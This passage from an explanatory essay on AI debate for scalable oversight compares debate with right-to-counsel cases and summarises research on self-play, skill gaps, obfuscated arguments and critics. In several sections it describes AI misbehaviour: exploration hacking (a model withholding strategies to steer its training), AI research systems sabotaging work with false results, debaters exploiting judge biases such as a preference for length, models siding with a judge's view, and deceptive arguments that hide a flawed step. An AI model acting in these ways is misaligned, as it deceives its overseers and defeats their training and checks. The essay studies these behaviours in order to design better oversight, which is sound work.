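It is also unclear whether the opponent has to improve along with the debater. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, examined this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each of 28 programming, logic and mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. The group calculated what would happen if the solver, the critic or both used only their most successful attempts. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but using the critic's best attempts instead of ordinary ones made no measurable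 difference.

Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in their 2026 training experiment. In preliminary runs, using a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. The two results may be compatible. Long training can produce a strategy that the model would almost never try, which picking the best of its existing attempts cannot do, and a critic that never changes cannot learn to respond to that strategy. Arcadia Alignment also acknowledges that its method could have missed a small benefit.

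### The easier side and the last word

To find out which of two debaters is better, researchers have each argue both answers and average the results. This makes the comparison fair, but in any single debate, one side still has to defend the harder answer, even when both sides are copies of the same model.

The designers of debate usually want that. Michael and colleagues noticed that their dishonest debaters often took longer to write a speech, even though the same people played both roles. They therefore showed the judge neither speech until both were finished, so that the delay would not reveal who was lying.

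But the wrong answer is sometimes easier to defend. For example, a debater might need only one sentence to say that a bridge has carried heavy lorries for 40 years, while its opponent needs a page of figures to explain why metal fatigue now makes the bridge unsafe. If a model is 100 Elo points worse when it argues for the correct answer, the judge of a debate between two copies will choose that answer only 36% of the time. Developers cannot give the correct side a stronger advocate, because they do not know which side is correct.

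Speaking order can also give one copy an advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates between four models in two formats. In the simultaneous format, neither debater could see the other's speech while writing its own. In the sequential format, the second debater could read the first one's latest speech before replying, and had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, so the second speaker would have won about 145 if order made no difference. It won far more in five of the six pairings.

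Fred Turner used the same advantage at Gideon's retrial, when he saved his theory about the missing Coke for his closing speech. AI developers can avoid it by making debaters speak simultaneously. They also have to correct for AI judges that favour a speech because it appears first or second on the page. Khan and colleagues did so by having the judge read every debate twice, with the speeches swapped the second time. This does not work for sequential debates, because a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers.

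Copies can also have unequal roles. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver and the critic shared all their weights. Before the team limited the length of critiques, the critic's answers kept getting longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. This bias helped the critic more than the solver, so sharing weights did not make the contest even.

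### Arguing against a belief

A lawyer who thinks the client is guilty may argue less convincingly than one who does not. In the 2025 study, Carro and colleagues tested whether something similar happens to language models. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked each of the four models every question several times and in different words, and treated an answer as the model's belief if it stayed the same. They dropped any question on which a model was inconsistent, which left 145.

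The models then debated these questions in pairs. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words and argued for both positions in different debates. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended the position they believed.

In a second test, by contrast, GPT-5 more often rated arguments against a model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence than the same model's arguments for it. GPT-5 was not told which were which. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they doubt how far this comparison holds.

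A simpler explanation for both results is that the debaters may have won because they shared the judge's opinion, not because believing a position made them more persuasive. For example, one question asks whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. The models consistently answered no, and the judge probably leaned the same way. A debater who had to defend cheating would then tend to lose, whatever it believed and however well it argued. Carro and colleagues' figures support this explanation, since in simultaneous debates the judge chose the same position on a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing for it.

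If belief does make a debater more persuasive, using two copies of the same model cannot remove the effect. The copies share their beliefs, so when the model believes one of the two answers, one copy has to argue against its belief. The other copy has the advantage, and it is defending the answer the model would have given without a debate. This helps when that answer is right, but makes the debate less likely to correct it when it is wrong. We can't tell from this study how large the effect would be, because its debaters were four different models and its questions had no correct answers.

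Letting the debaters choose their sides may also leave one answer without an advocate. When Carro and colleagues told a model about a judge whose views conflicted with the model's belief, the model often chose to defend the judge's view. In the 2018 design, where each debater states its own answer, two copies could both choose the answer the judge wants to hear.

### Mistakes that both copies make

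At Gideon's retrial, both sides had competent lawyers, but neither knew beforehand that Henry Cook's theft case had gone to a juvenile court. Two copies of one model are especially likely to miss the same fact, because they learned from the same material.

Suppose a model misreads the weight limit of 10 bridges out of every 100. An unrelated critic who notices 80% of such errors would miss two. A copy of the model might miss all 10 if whatever misled the first copy also misleads the second.

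Identical debaters protect better against deception than against honest mistakes. If Alice knows that the repair certificate covers only the north span, Bob probably knows it too and can expose a lie about it. Deception can still succeed if Alice makes a long false argument in which neither copy can find the faulty step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Copies of a model can catch some of each other's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that their critic stopped improving fairly early in debate training. To see whether it had reached the limit of its ability, they trained the same model to mark solutions as right or wrong, using an answer key. It learned to do this accurately, so it could spot many errors in solutions that a copy of itself had written. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it learned only slowly. They suspect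 that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the model to learn from.

### Making sure the advocate learns the job

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges who chose the wrong answer after a debate most often did so because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually because it chose poor quotations. Its opponent was a copy of the same model, so matching the two sides' skill was not enough to ensure that the honest one argued well. The complexity theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters play optimally. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should instead focus on learning.

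In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what developers would have to show to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the system through debate to give correct answers. The first claim in the safety case is that this training has taught the system to play the debate game well.

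More exactly, training must have come close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could win more by switching to any other strategy. Training can also stop at a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help but a very different strategy would. If neither Alice nor Bob ever thinks to look for inspections made after a flood, their debates will be evenly matched and their results will stop changing, just as they would at a global equilibrium.

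Buhl and colleagues worry most about a version of this that they call exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. If both copies hold back the same counterargument, neither gains an advantage. Such a debater would be an advocate in little more than name, like the lawyers in *Powell v. Alabama*.

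They therefore require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters are not giving up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. One of their ideas is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. In a zero-sum game at equilibrium, no change in Bob's strategy can lower Alice's reward, so if her reward stays about the same, that is evidence that she was already playing well. But the test depends on Bob making a real effort, and if he is a copy of a model that holds back, he may hold back too. Other ideas include estimating from a trusted model how much reward further exploration should bring, and examining a model's internal workings for signs of an untried strategy.

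None of this is a guarantee yet, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody currently knows how to obtain a robust one. They call their view that exploration hacking is the main danger "mostly a hunch", and they have no good evidence that training won't get stuck even if no model holds back.

Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment is somewhat encouraging. They instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and at first it did, writing in one early attempt, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training rewarded it for convincing the judge, it learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver that had never received it. They describe this as a fairly mild test. A model merely following an instruction will sometimes slip and give a correct answer, which training can then reward, whereas a model that is exploration hacking would take care not to slip.

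Michael and colleagues add that dishonest debaters need thorough training too. If developers only use models already trained to be helpful and honest, the honest debater never practises against the best lies. A more capable model might later discover those lies and use them against an opponent that cannot rebut them.

Even a sound exploration guarantee would show only that both debaters are good at winning. Buhl and colleagues' safety case also needs the claim that debaters who play well will nearly always be correct. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, a debater that has tried every strategy will have found ways to exploit them.

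## When the honest debater is weaker than its opponent

Gideon argued his own case at his first trial, but he was much less capable than the prosecutor. The same imbalance occurs in AI debate when both answers have an advocate but the honest debater is less capable. Developers can prevent this by running two copies of one model, but they may not always want to. For instance, if they distrust a new model, they may prefer to have an older one argue against it.

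### What a skill gap does to the verdicts

The Elo formula gives a rough idea of the damage. In this illustration, which uses invented figures, the honest debater wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(*a* + *s*)/400)).

Here *a* is the advantage, in Elo points, of arguing for the correct answer, and *s* is the honest debater's skill rating minus the dishonest debater's. If *a* is 100, the results are:

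| The honest debater is | *s* | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 300 points weaker | −300 | 24% |
| equally skilled | 0 | 64% |
| 300 points stronger | +300 | 91% |

If developers randomly assign the two answers to debaters who are 300 points apart, the honest debater will be the weaker one half the time. The judge will then be right in about 57% of debates, compared with 64% if the debaters were equal. With a gap of 600 points, the figure falls to 52%, and the verdict depends mostly on which debater argues better.

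A verdict for the weaker debater is more likely to be correct than a verdict for the stronger one. In 200 debates, the weaker debater defends the correct answer 100 times and wins 24 of those debates. It defends the wrong answer in the other 100 and wins 9. It is therefore right in 24 of its 33 wins, or about 73%. The stronger debater wins 91 times with the correct answer and 76 times with the wrong one, so it is right in only about 54% of its wins.

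In a trial like Gideon's, the prosecutor is always the stronger side. If half the defendants were guilty and the jury ignored the burden of proof, 73% of acquittals and 54% of convictions would be correct. A higher court could learn little more about a defendant's guilt from a conviction than from a coin toss, which is close to what Justice Black meant when he said that such a trial cannot assure fairness.

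Unlike a court, developers can repeat each debate with the sides swapped. With the same figures, and if the two runs are independent, the correct answer wins both times on 22% of questions and the wrong answer on 7%, so an answer that wins twice is right about 76% of the time. Equal debaters would do no better on this measure, but one answer would win twice on 54% of questions instead of 29%, so the skill gap mainly makes the repeated debates less decisive.

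The illustration's most doubtful assumption is that *a* is the same for every debater, because Khan and colleagues found that it grew with skill. Carro and colleagues (2025) also point out that a debater assigned the correct answer may not believe it, and that one who sincerely believes the wrong answer may defend it just as effectively. A weaker model is probably mistaken more often, so *a* could be negative on some questions. If it were −100, an honest debater who was also 300 points weaker would win only 9% of the time.

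### Few experiments with unequal debaters

Few published experiments have deliberately set a strong debater against a weak one and counted how often the judge was right. Khan and colleagues matched unequal debaters in a tournament, but they measured judge accuracy only in debates between copies of the same model. Reedi and colleagues later defined accuracy in the same way. The most lopsided matches were probably rare in Khan's tournament, because each debater played only four matches and the Swiss system from chess tends to pair competitors with similar records.

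In 2024, Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, using 512 pairings across their tasks. All five did better when they argued for the correct answer, as the illustration assumes, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. The team did not report how accurate the judge was at each size of skill gap. The debaters also gave only opening arguments, without the replies in which a weaker debater may suffer most.

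The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues used the same debater throughout and varied only the judge. They also explain why a model's score on a knowledge test is a poor measure of its strength as a debater. Such tests don't measure how well a dishonest debater can argue for a position that contradicts what it knows, or build evidence for that position.

*Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration* (2023) paired unequal models. On questions of physical common sense, ChatGPT scored 81% alone and GPT-4 scored 95%. After debating each other they scored 93%, slightly worse than GPT-4 alone. When ChatGPT debated a model closer to its own level, which scored 77% alone, the pair reached 85%, more than either scored alone. GPT-4 usually kept its answer while ChatGPT gave way. But the models could change their answers, and nobody assigned GPT-4 a wrong answer to defend, so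 the stronger side was usually the correct one. The experiment shows that a stronger model tends to prevail, but not how often it would prevail when arguing for an answer it knew was false.

### A gap between the debaters and the judge

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how oversight depends on skill gaps, and one of its figures looks like the missing result. The team studied four games in which one AI model tries to get past another that oversees it. In the debate game, two debaters argued for three rounds, and the judge succeeded by choosing the correct answer. The team measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, and calculated separate Elo ratings for each model as a debater and as a judge.

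On a set of questions about common misconceptions, models with greater general ability were better judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed flat. Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern on two other sets of questions, and on a fourth, neither rating changed much. Using the fitted lines, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the model to be overseen is 400 points above the first judge. A judge who guesses would be right 50% of the time. The estimate assumes the best number of intermediate steps, in which each model that passes becomes the judge of a stronger one.

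The 400-point gap is between the judge and the debaters. Both debaters appear to have been the same model, so the estimate does not show what happens when the honest debater is outmatched. The flat line for debaters seems to conflict with Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters lead to better verdicts. But with only 20 questions in each set, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

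### An argument that neither side can take apart

An obfuscated argument contains a faulty step that neither side can find, so even an honest debater as skilled as its opponent may be unable to answer it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain it using prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

A quick calculation can show that some numbers are not prime without finding their factors. If *p* is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal that its factors are 7 and 13. A computer can quickly run a more reliable test of this kind on a number with 600 digits. But if that number is the product of two large random primes, nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find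 them.

Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime:

1. A number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here has about 300 digits. Alice splits the range of possible factors into two halves and says that neither half contains one.
2. Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that one of her two statements is false. He cannot tell which, so he guesses.
3. Alice splits the half he chose and again says that neither part contains a factor.
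4. After about a thousand splits, one possible factor is left and the judge tries it. Unless Bob has guessed correctly every time, it does not divide the number, and Alice wins.

In the earlier debate about primes below 16, Bob won because he could count the primes in each half. Here he has no such method. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she can defeat him without being more skilled than he is.

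Bob could tell the judge that one of Alice's statements must be false, without knowing which. But a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint about a long, correct argument, and the judge would see much the same thing. In this example, Bob could present the quick test as his own proof, but an expert who distrusts a conclusion because of long experience may have no proof that a layman could follow. Obfuscated arguments also appeared outside mathematics, when Barnes and her colleagues had people debate physics questions.

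### Writing out every step

The 2018 theorem avoids this difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater's power and leaves the opponent's unlimited. "Doubly efficient" means the honest debater and the judge can both do their work in a reasonable time.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the reasoning has *T* steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*. The logarithm grows slowly (to base 2, it is about 13 for 10,000 steps), so the work grows only a little faster than the task. The number of human judgements does not grow with *T*.

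Unlimited power does not help a dishonest debater. If Alice is dishonest, she has to write down a false step somewhere, and Bob can check every step. If Bob is dishonest, he has no false step to find, because Alice's argument is correct. The protocol also allows cross-examination, in which the judge or a debater questions separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. A debater that changes its story to suit the question is likely to contradict itself.

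People do not always agree about whether a step is right, so a second version asks Alice for the probability that a human would accept it. For example, in a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

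In this version, the honest debater wins with probability at least 60%. Holding 101 independent debates and taking the majority verdict would raise that to about 98%. But how much human effort this version saves depends on the argument. If small errors in many judgements can add up to a different conclusion, the judge has to consult people much more often.

The honest debater must be able to check the whole argument and predict what people would think of any step in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can make these predictions. The argument must also be short enough to write out in steps that people could check if they had the time. A powerful AI system may reach some correct conclusions for which no such argument exists.

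### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

The 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, does not require a full written argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each part is true and does not have to find a false one. Alice then chooses a part and says whether his figure is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right and loses that amount if she is wrong.

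A simplified one-round debate shows how this deals with an obfuscated argument. Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the part is true and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

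If Alice knew which part was false, she could avoid it and gain 0.1 every time. Bob could stop her only if he knew as much as she does about where the flaw is likely to be, because he would then give that part a lower probability and the others a higher one.

The full protocol continues for several rounds, with larger rewards in each, and a human judges the last part. An honest Alice can win against a Bob with any amount of computing power if she can answer every part correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts cannot change the probability of the whole by much.

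Without this condition, Bob can defeat a good argument by doubting each step slightly. If a proof has 100 steps that must all be right, and Bob gives each an independent 99% chance, the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to reject unstable arguments, even correct ones, because the protocol cannot distinguish the correct ones from the false ones. They suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in a form that a computer can check, and use this kind of debate for other claims.

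An honest Bob needs more computing power than a dishonest Alice, though he does not need a stable argument. The paper describes the two debaters' efforts as comparable, but the amount of computing it proves is enough for Bob includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 64 for two parts, 32,768 for five and more than a billion for ten. The guarantee is therefore useful only when Alice splits her claims into very few parts at a time.

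The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which developers do not have, so training would have to find him some other way. His strategy depends on the Alice he faces, and it works on average over many questions, not necessarily on each one. The main theorem originally contained an error in its definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and fixed in a version dated July 2026.

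### Checking a part at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for the same class of problems that removes several of these weaknesses. Again Alice splits her claim into parts, but this time she says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors or choose a part for further debate.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which those are, he can choose one of the 66 at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of picking one she is wrong about.

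If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could make the claim false, and Bob's chance of finding it might be as low as one in 50. The rules let Bob point out that the argument is this fragile, and Alice then loses immediately. Li and colleagues consider this rule reasonable, since an argument that depends on every one of many imprecise human judgements deserves suspicion.

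They measure fragility by fractional block sensitivity, written *ρ*. To calculate it, Bob gives each part of the argument a weight, so that any set of parts whose errors could overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. *ρ* is the smallest possible total weight of all the parts. Each of the 66 papers needs a weight of 1/17, so *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. For the 50 papers it is 50, and for a proof with 100 steps that must all be right it is 100. Bob then picks parts with probability proportional to their weight.

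If each part splits into further parts, and this happens *d* times, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64, so the developers would have to run about 190 debates for a 95% chance of catching Alice. Checking every part instead would take nearly a million checks if every claim has 99 parts.

Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters in this protocol, so neither can do better by lying, whatever the other does. The guarantee also holds for each question separately. An honest Bob can face an Alice with unlimited computing power, because he only needs to understand how her conclusion depends on its parts, calculate the weights and pick at random. An honest Alice has a harder job, because she has to find a way to split the claim that is not too fragile and answer every part correctly.

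Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which people can consult but whose workings nobody can inspect. Suppose that every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, that there are *d* levels, and that each part at the bottom needs a separate judgement. If Bob and the judge are to be right with a probability of at least 1 − *ε* whether or not the claim is true, they need at least

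(1 − 2*ε*) *ρ*^*d*

human judgements between them, including any that Bob predicts for himself. For 90% reliability with *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is 52 judgements. With *ρ* = 50, it is 100,000.

This limit applies even if Bob is honest, cooperates fully with the judge, sees the entire argument and has unlimited computing power. A cleverer advocate therefore cannot fix a debate about a very fragile argument unless he can also predict an enormous number of human judgements.

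If the argument is robust enough, the judge may not need Bob. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, presents protocols in which a judge checks a single AI system with no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols need an extra assumption, either that the result survives errors in a small share of the human judgements or that the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern.

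### Does the opponent's skill matter?

Black's third premise was that the opponent has a skilled advocate. Whether that puts the honest side at a disadvantage depends on the rules of the debate and, in two of these protocols, on whether the honest side is making the claim or challenging it:

| Protocol and honest side | What the honest side must be able to do | Limit on the opponent's computing power |
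|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, either side | Check every written step and predict human judgements | None |
| Prover-estimator debate, honest Alice | Answer every part of a stable argument | None |
| Prover-estimator debate, honest Bob | Estimate where flaws lie about as well as Alice can, using more computing power | Less than Bob's |
| The 2026 protocol, honest Alice | Answer every part of an argument with low sensitivity | None |
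| The 2026 protocol, honest Bob | Calculate the sensitivity and pick parts at random | None |

In four of the five cases, the theorems show that a more powerful opponent need not put the honest side at a disadvantage. If the honest debater meets a fixed standard, the opponent's extra power makes no difference. The skill gap *s* in the Elo illustration is therefore an avoidable feature of debate. It describes debates in which a judge reads two speeches and picks the more convincing one, as in most experiments so far.

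The exception is an honest Bob in prover-estimator debate. He cannot be weaker than a dishonest Alice, so this half of the 2025 theorem does not refute Black's third premise.

In other cases, the argument depends on Black's second premise, that a layman cannot present his case adequately. If the prosecutor at Gideon's first trial had written out every step of the case, Gideon would still have had to notice which step he could challenge. He did not know that drunkenness could be a defence, so he probably would not have challenged the step about his intent. Similarly, a weak AI model that has the correct answer but cannot explain it part by part will lose as Alice under any of these rules.

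An honest critic needs the least skill when it picks at random which parts of the argument to challenge. One random challenge usually misses the flaw, but an AI developer can rerun the debate until one hits it, whereas a court cannot hold a trial 190 times. This suggests that one way to use a trusted but weaker model is to have it challenge a stronger model's claims. The weaker model would not need to understand the subject well enough to find the errors, although it would still have to see how the conclusion depends on its parts.

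Under that arrangement, the stronger model loses even when its answer is correct if its only argument for that answer is fragile, and the developers learn nothing about whether the answer was true. The theorems also show only that winning strategies exist, not that a language model will learn them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to future experiments to find out how to train language models using the main ideas of their protocol.

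## When an opposing advocate is assigned but does not help the judge

Assigning a lawyer to a defendant, or a debater to a correct answer, does not always help, because the advocate may do nothing useful or the judge may not use what the advocate says. Courts had to deal with useless advocates long before *Gideon*.

### Lawyers in name only

In *Powell v. Alabama*, the defendants formally had lawyers. The trial judge said he had appointed every member of the local bar for the arraignment, the hearing where the defendants entered their pleas, and expected them to keep helping if nobody else appeared. When the first trial opened six days after the indictment, nobody answered for the defendants. A Tennessee lawyer named Roddy, who had come at the request of people interested in the case, told the judge that he had not prepared, did not know Alabama procedure, and thought the defendants would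 be better off without him. A local lawyer offered to help him, the judge said "All right", and the three trials went ahead, each lasting no more than a day.

Alabama argued that the appointed lawyers were capable and had done everything they knew how to do. The U.S. Supreme Court called the appointment "little more than an expansive gesture" and held that the defendants had not had counsel "in any substantial sense". Justice Sutherland reasoned that lawyers whom a judge appoints as a group do not feel the individual duty that a single named lawyer would. One leading member of the local bar had joined the prosecution. No one had investigated the case in the days before the trial, when a lawyer would normally look for witnesses.

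Justice Sutherland wrote for the Court that neither the lawyers nor the trial court could say what a thorough investigation might have found. The Court did not try to work out whether better lawyers would have won.

### The two decisions of 1984

More often, a lawyer turns up but does the job badly. The Philadelphia murder cases show how much a lawyer's quality can affect a sentence, but not how bad a lawyer must be before a court should set the result aside. The Supreme Court addressed that question in two decisions on the same day in May 1984.

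In *United States v. Cronic*, the government had spent four and a half years investigating a fraud. The defendant, Cronic, had an appointed lawyer who practised real-estate law and had 25 days to prepare. An appeals court inferred from circumstances like these that the defence must have been inadequate. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because the circumstances did not show that the lawyer had failed to act as the government's adversary. Cronic would have to point to specific errors. A court may presume that a trial was unfair only in extreme cases, such as when the lawyer does not contest the prosecution's case at all, or when hardly any lawyer could have defended the client effectively under the conditions, as in *Powell*.

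The U.S. Supreme Court's *Strickland v. Washington* (1984) set the test for ordinary bad work by defense lawyers. David Washington had pleaded guilty to three murders in Florida. His lawyer, an experienced criminal lawyer, lost hope after Washington confessed to two of the murders against the lawyer's advice. Before the sentencing hearing, the lawyer talked to Washington and telephoned his wife and mother, but did not look for other character witnesses or request a psychiatric examination. He relied on what Washington had already told the judge about his money troubles, partly to prevent the prosecution from cross-examining Washington about them or calling its own psychiatrist. The judge sentenced Washington to death. Washington later produced statements from 14 friends, neighbours and relatives who would have testified for him.

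Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court must ask whether the lawyer's conduct so damaged the contest between the two sides that nobody can rely on the trial to have reached "a just result". To win, a defendant must show that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness, and judges must start from a strong presumption that it did not. The defendant must also show a "reasonable probability" that the result would have been different without the errors. That probability may be less than one half, but it must be high enough to undermine confidence in the outcome. Washington failed on both counts because the Court thought that his lawyer's choices were reasonable and that the new evidence would hardly have affected the sentence.

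Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that a standard of "reasonableness" is too vague to produce consistent decisions. He also doubted that a court can tell from a trial record what a good lawyer would have achieved, because the evidence that would show the harm may be missing if the defendant's actual lawyer never looked for it.

Black had made nearly the same objection to the case-by-case rule in *Betts*. *Gideon* abolished that rule for defendants with no lawyer, but *Strickland* in effect adopted a similar one for defendants with a bad lawyer. The majority did so for a practical reason, which was that a state can provide a lawyer in every serious case but not one who makes no mistakes, and almost every convicted defendant can find something the lawyer might have done differently. Marshall's objection is still a good one. When it is easier to dismiss a claim for lack of effect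 on the result, *Strickland* even directs courts to do so without deciding whether the lawyer did a bad job.

A court applying *Strickland* has to imagine how the trial would have gone with a better lawyer, but AI developers can put the same question to the judge with and without an opposing advocate and compare the verdicts.

### Adding a critic

Elasky and colleagues made this comparison in May 2026 with five pairs of AI models. The stronger model in each pair served as both proposer and critic. The proposer wrote a solution to a problem and argued for it. The critic read the solution and could either agree or object, giving its reasons. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, and the critic lost if it had opposed a solution that the judge accepted. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

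The judge could see the whole problem and the whole solution, so a critic could not help just by quoting text the judge hadn't seen. Three of the pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems. The other two worked on 120 logic puzzles from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. An answer key that the judge never saw determined whether each solution was right.

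The team measured the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy is misleading when most solutions are right. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and one for how well it identifies incorrect ones. Each score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

A hit is an incorrect solution that the judge rejects, a miss is an incorrect solution that the judge accepts, and a false alarm is a correct solution that the judge rejects.

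Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts all 100 is right 80% of the time. That judge's F1 is 0.89 for correct solutions but zero for incorrect ones, so the macro-F1 is only 0.44. Another judge accepts 72 of the correct solutions and rejects 12 of the 20 incorrect ones. This judge is right 84% of the time, just four points more, but the two F1 scores are 0.90 and 0.60, so the macro-F1 is 0.75.

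Adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs and made no detectable difference for the other two. Where it helped, the improvement came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. For example, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted a solution on 18% of the logic puzzles after consultancy and on 8% after debate.

A critic can also be useful when it agrees with the proposed solution, unlike a defence lawyer, who cannot help a court by agreeing with the prosecutor. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly rejected a correct solution on 21% of the puzzles when it saw only the solution, with no arguments, and on fewer than 1% when it also saw the critic's opening statement.

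Giving the judge more to read does not alone explain the benefit. On two of the programming pairs, the team replaced the single consultant with two, each defending its own solution. Macro-F1 did not detectably change for one pair and fell by nearly six points for the other.

### What the critic and the judge each have to do

Elasky and colleagues concluded that a critic helps when it can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge can from the solution alone, and when the judge checks what the critic says instead of merely summarising it.

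In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was clearly better than the judge, and judges who saw the critic's opening statement ended within three points of the critic's own score. In the other two pairs, the critic and the judge were about equally good. In all five pairs, the models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this difference alone did not predict where a critic would help.

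To find out whether judges checked anything, the team had Claude Opus read the judges' explanations and record whether each judge had done work of its own, such as tracing a program step by step. The last two columns of this table give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so:

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
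|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gpt-oss judge's rate of checking fell from 82% to 31% once it had a critic. These percentages are rough, because each is based on fewer than a hundred explanations from the programming judges and the team had not compared Claude's labels with a person's. But the drop is too large for those limitations to explain.

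Two programming problems show the difference. In one, the program had to build a tree, a set of points that branch out from a root. Each point's size is the number of points below it plus one for itself, and the sizes had to add up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, because the root has size 3 and the other two have size 1 each. The program should have refused a total of 3 or 4, but it refused only totals below 3. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples supplied with the problem, found that they worked, and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge recalculated it, made up a small test that neither debater had tried, and saw the program fail.

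In the other problem, the program should have printed 1 for an input of zero, but it printed 4. The critic raised this case, although it misreported what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge replied that the program treated zero as a special case and printed 1, but the program contained no such special case. The judge declared the critic wrong and reported 99% confidence.

Telling a judge to check for itself can also cause errors. On a third problem, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, had been told to verify everything itself, and it rejected the program because of a bug that an earlier line prevented. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the instruction encouraged the judge to invent faults. When they gave this judge simpler instructions, it did better after consultancy and about the same after debate, so the gain from the critic fell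 from 14.0 points to 7.3. They treat the smaller figure as more reliable.

They also replaced this judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that played the critic. Under the original instructions, the gain from adding a critic shrank to 3.3 points. The verdicts after debate were about as good as before, but the stronger judge did better without the critic. The condition about the critic's ability would predict this result.

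After the opening statements, the proposer and critic exchanged rebuttals, but these made no measurable difference to the scores. For the three pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems. Arnesen and colleagues had found a similar result. Elasky and colleagues tested only finished models, so rebuttals might still be useful in training.

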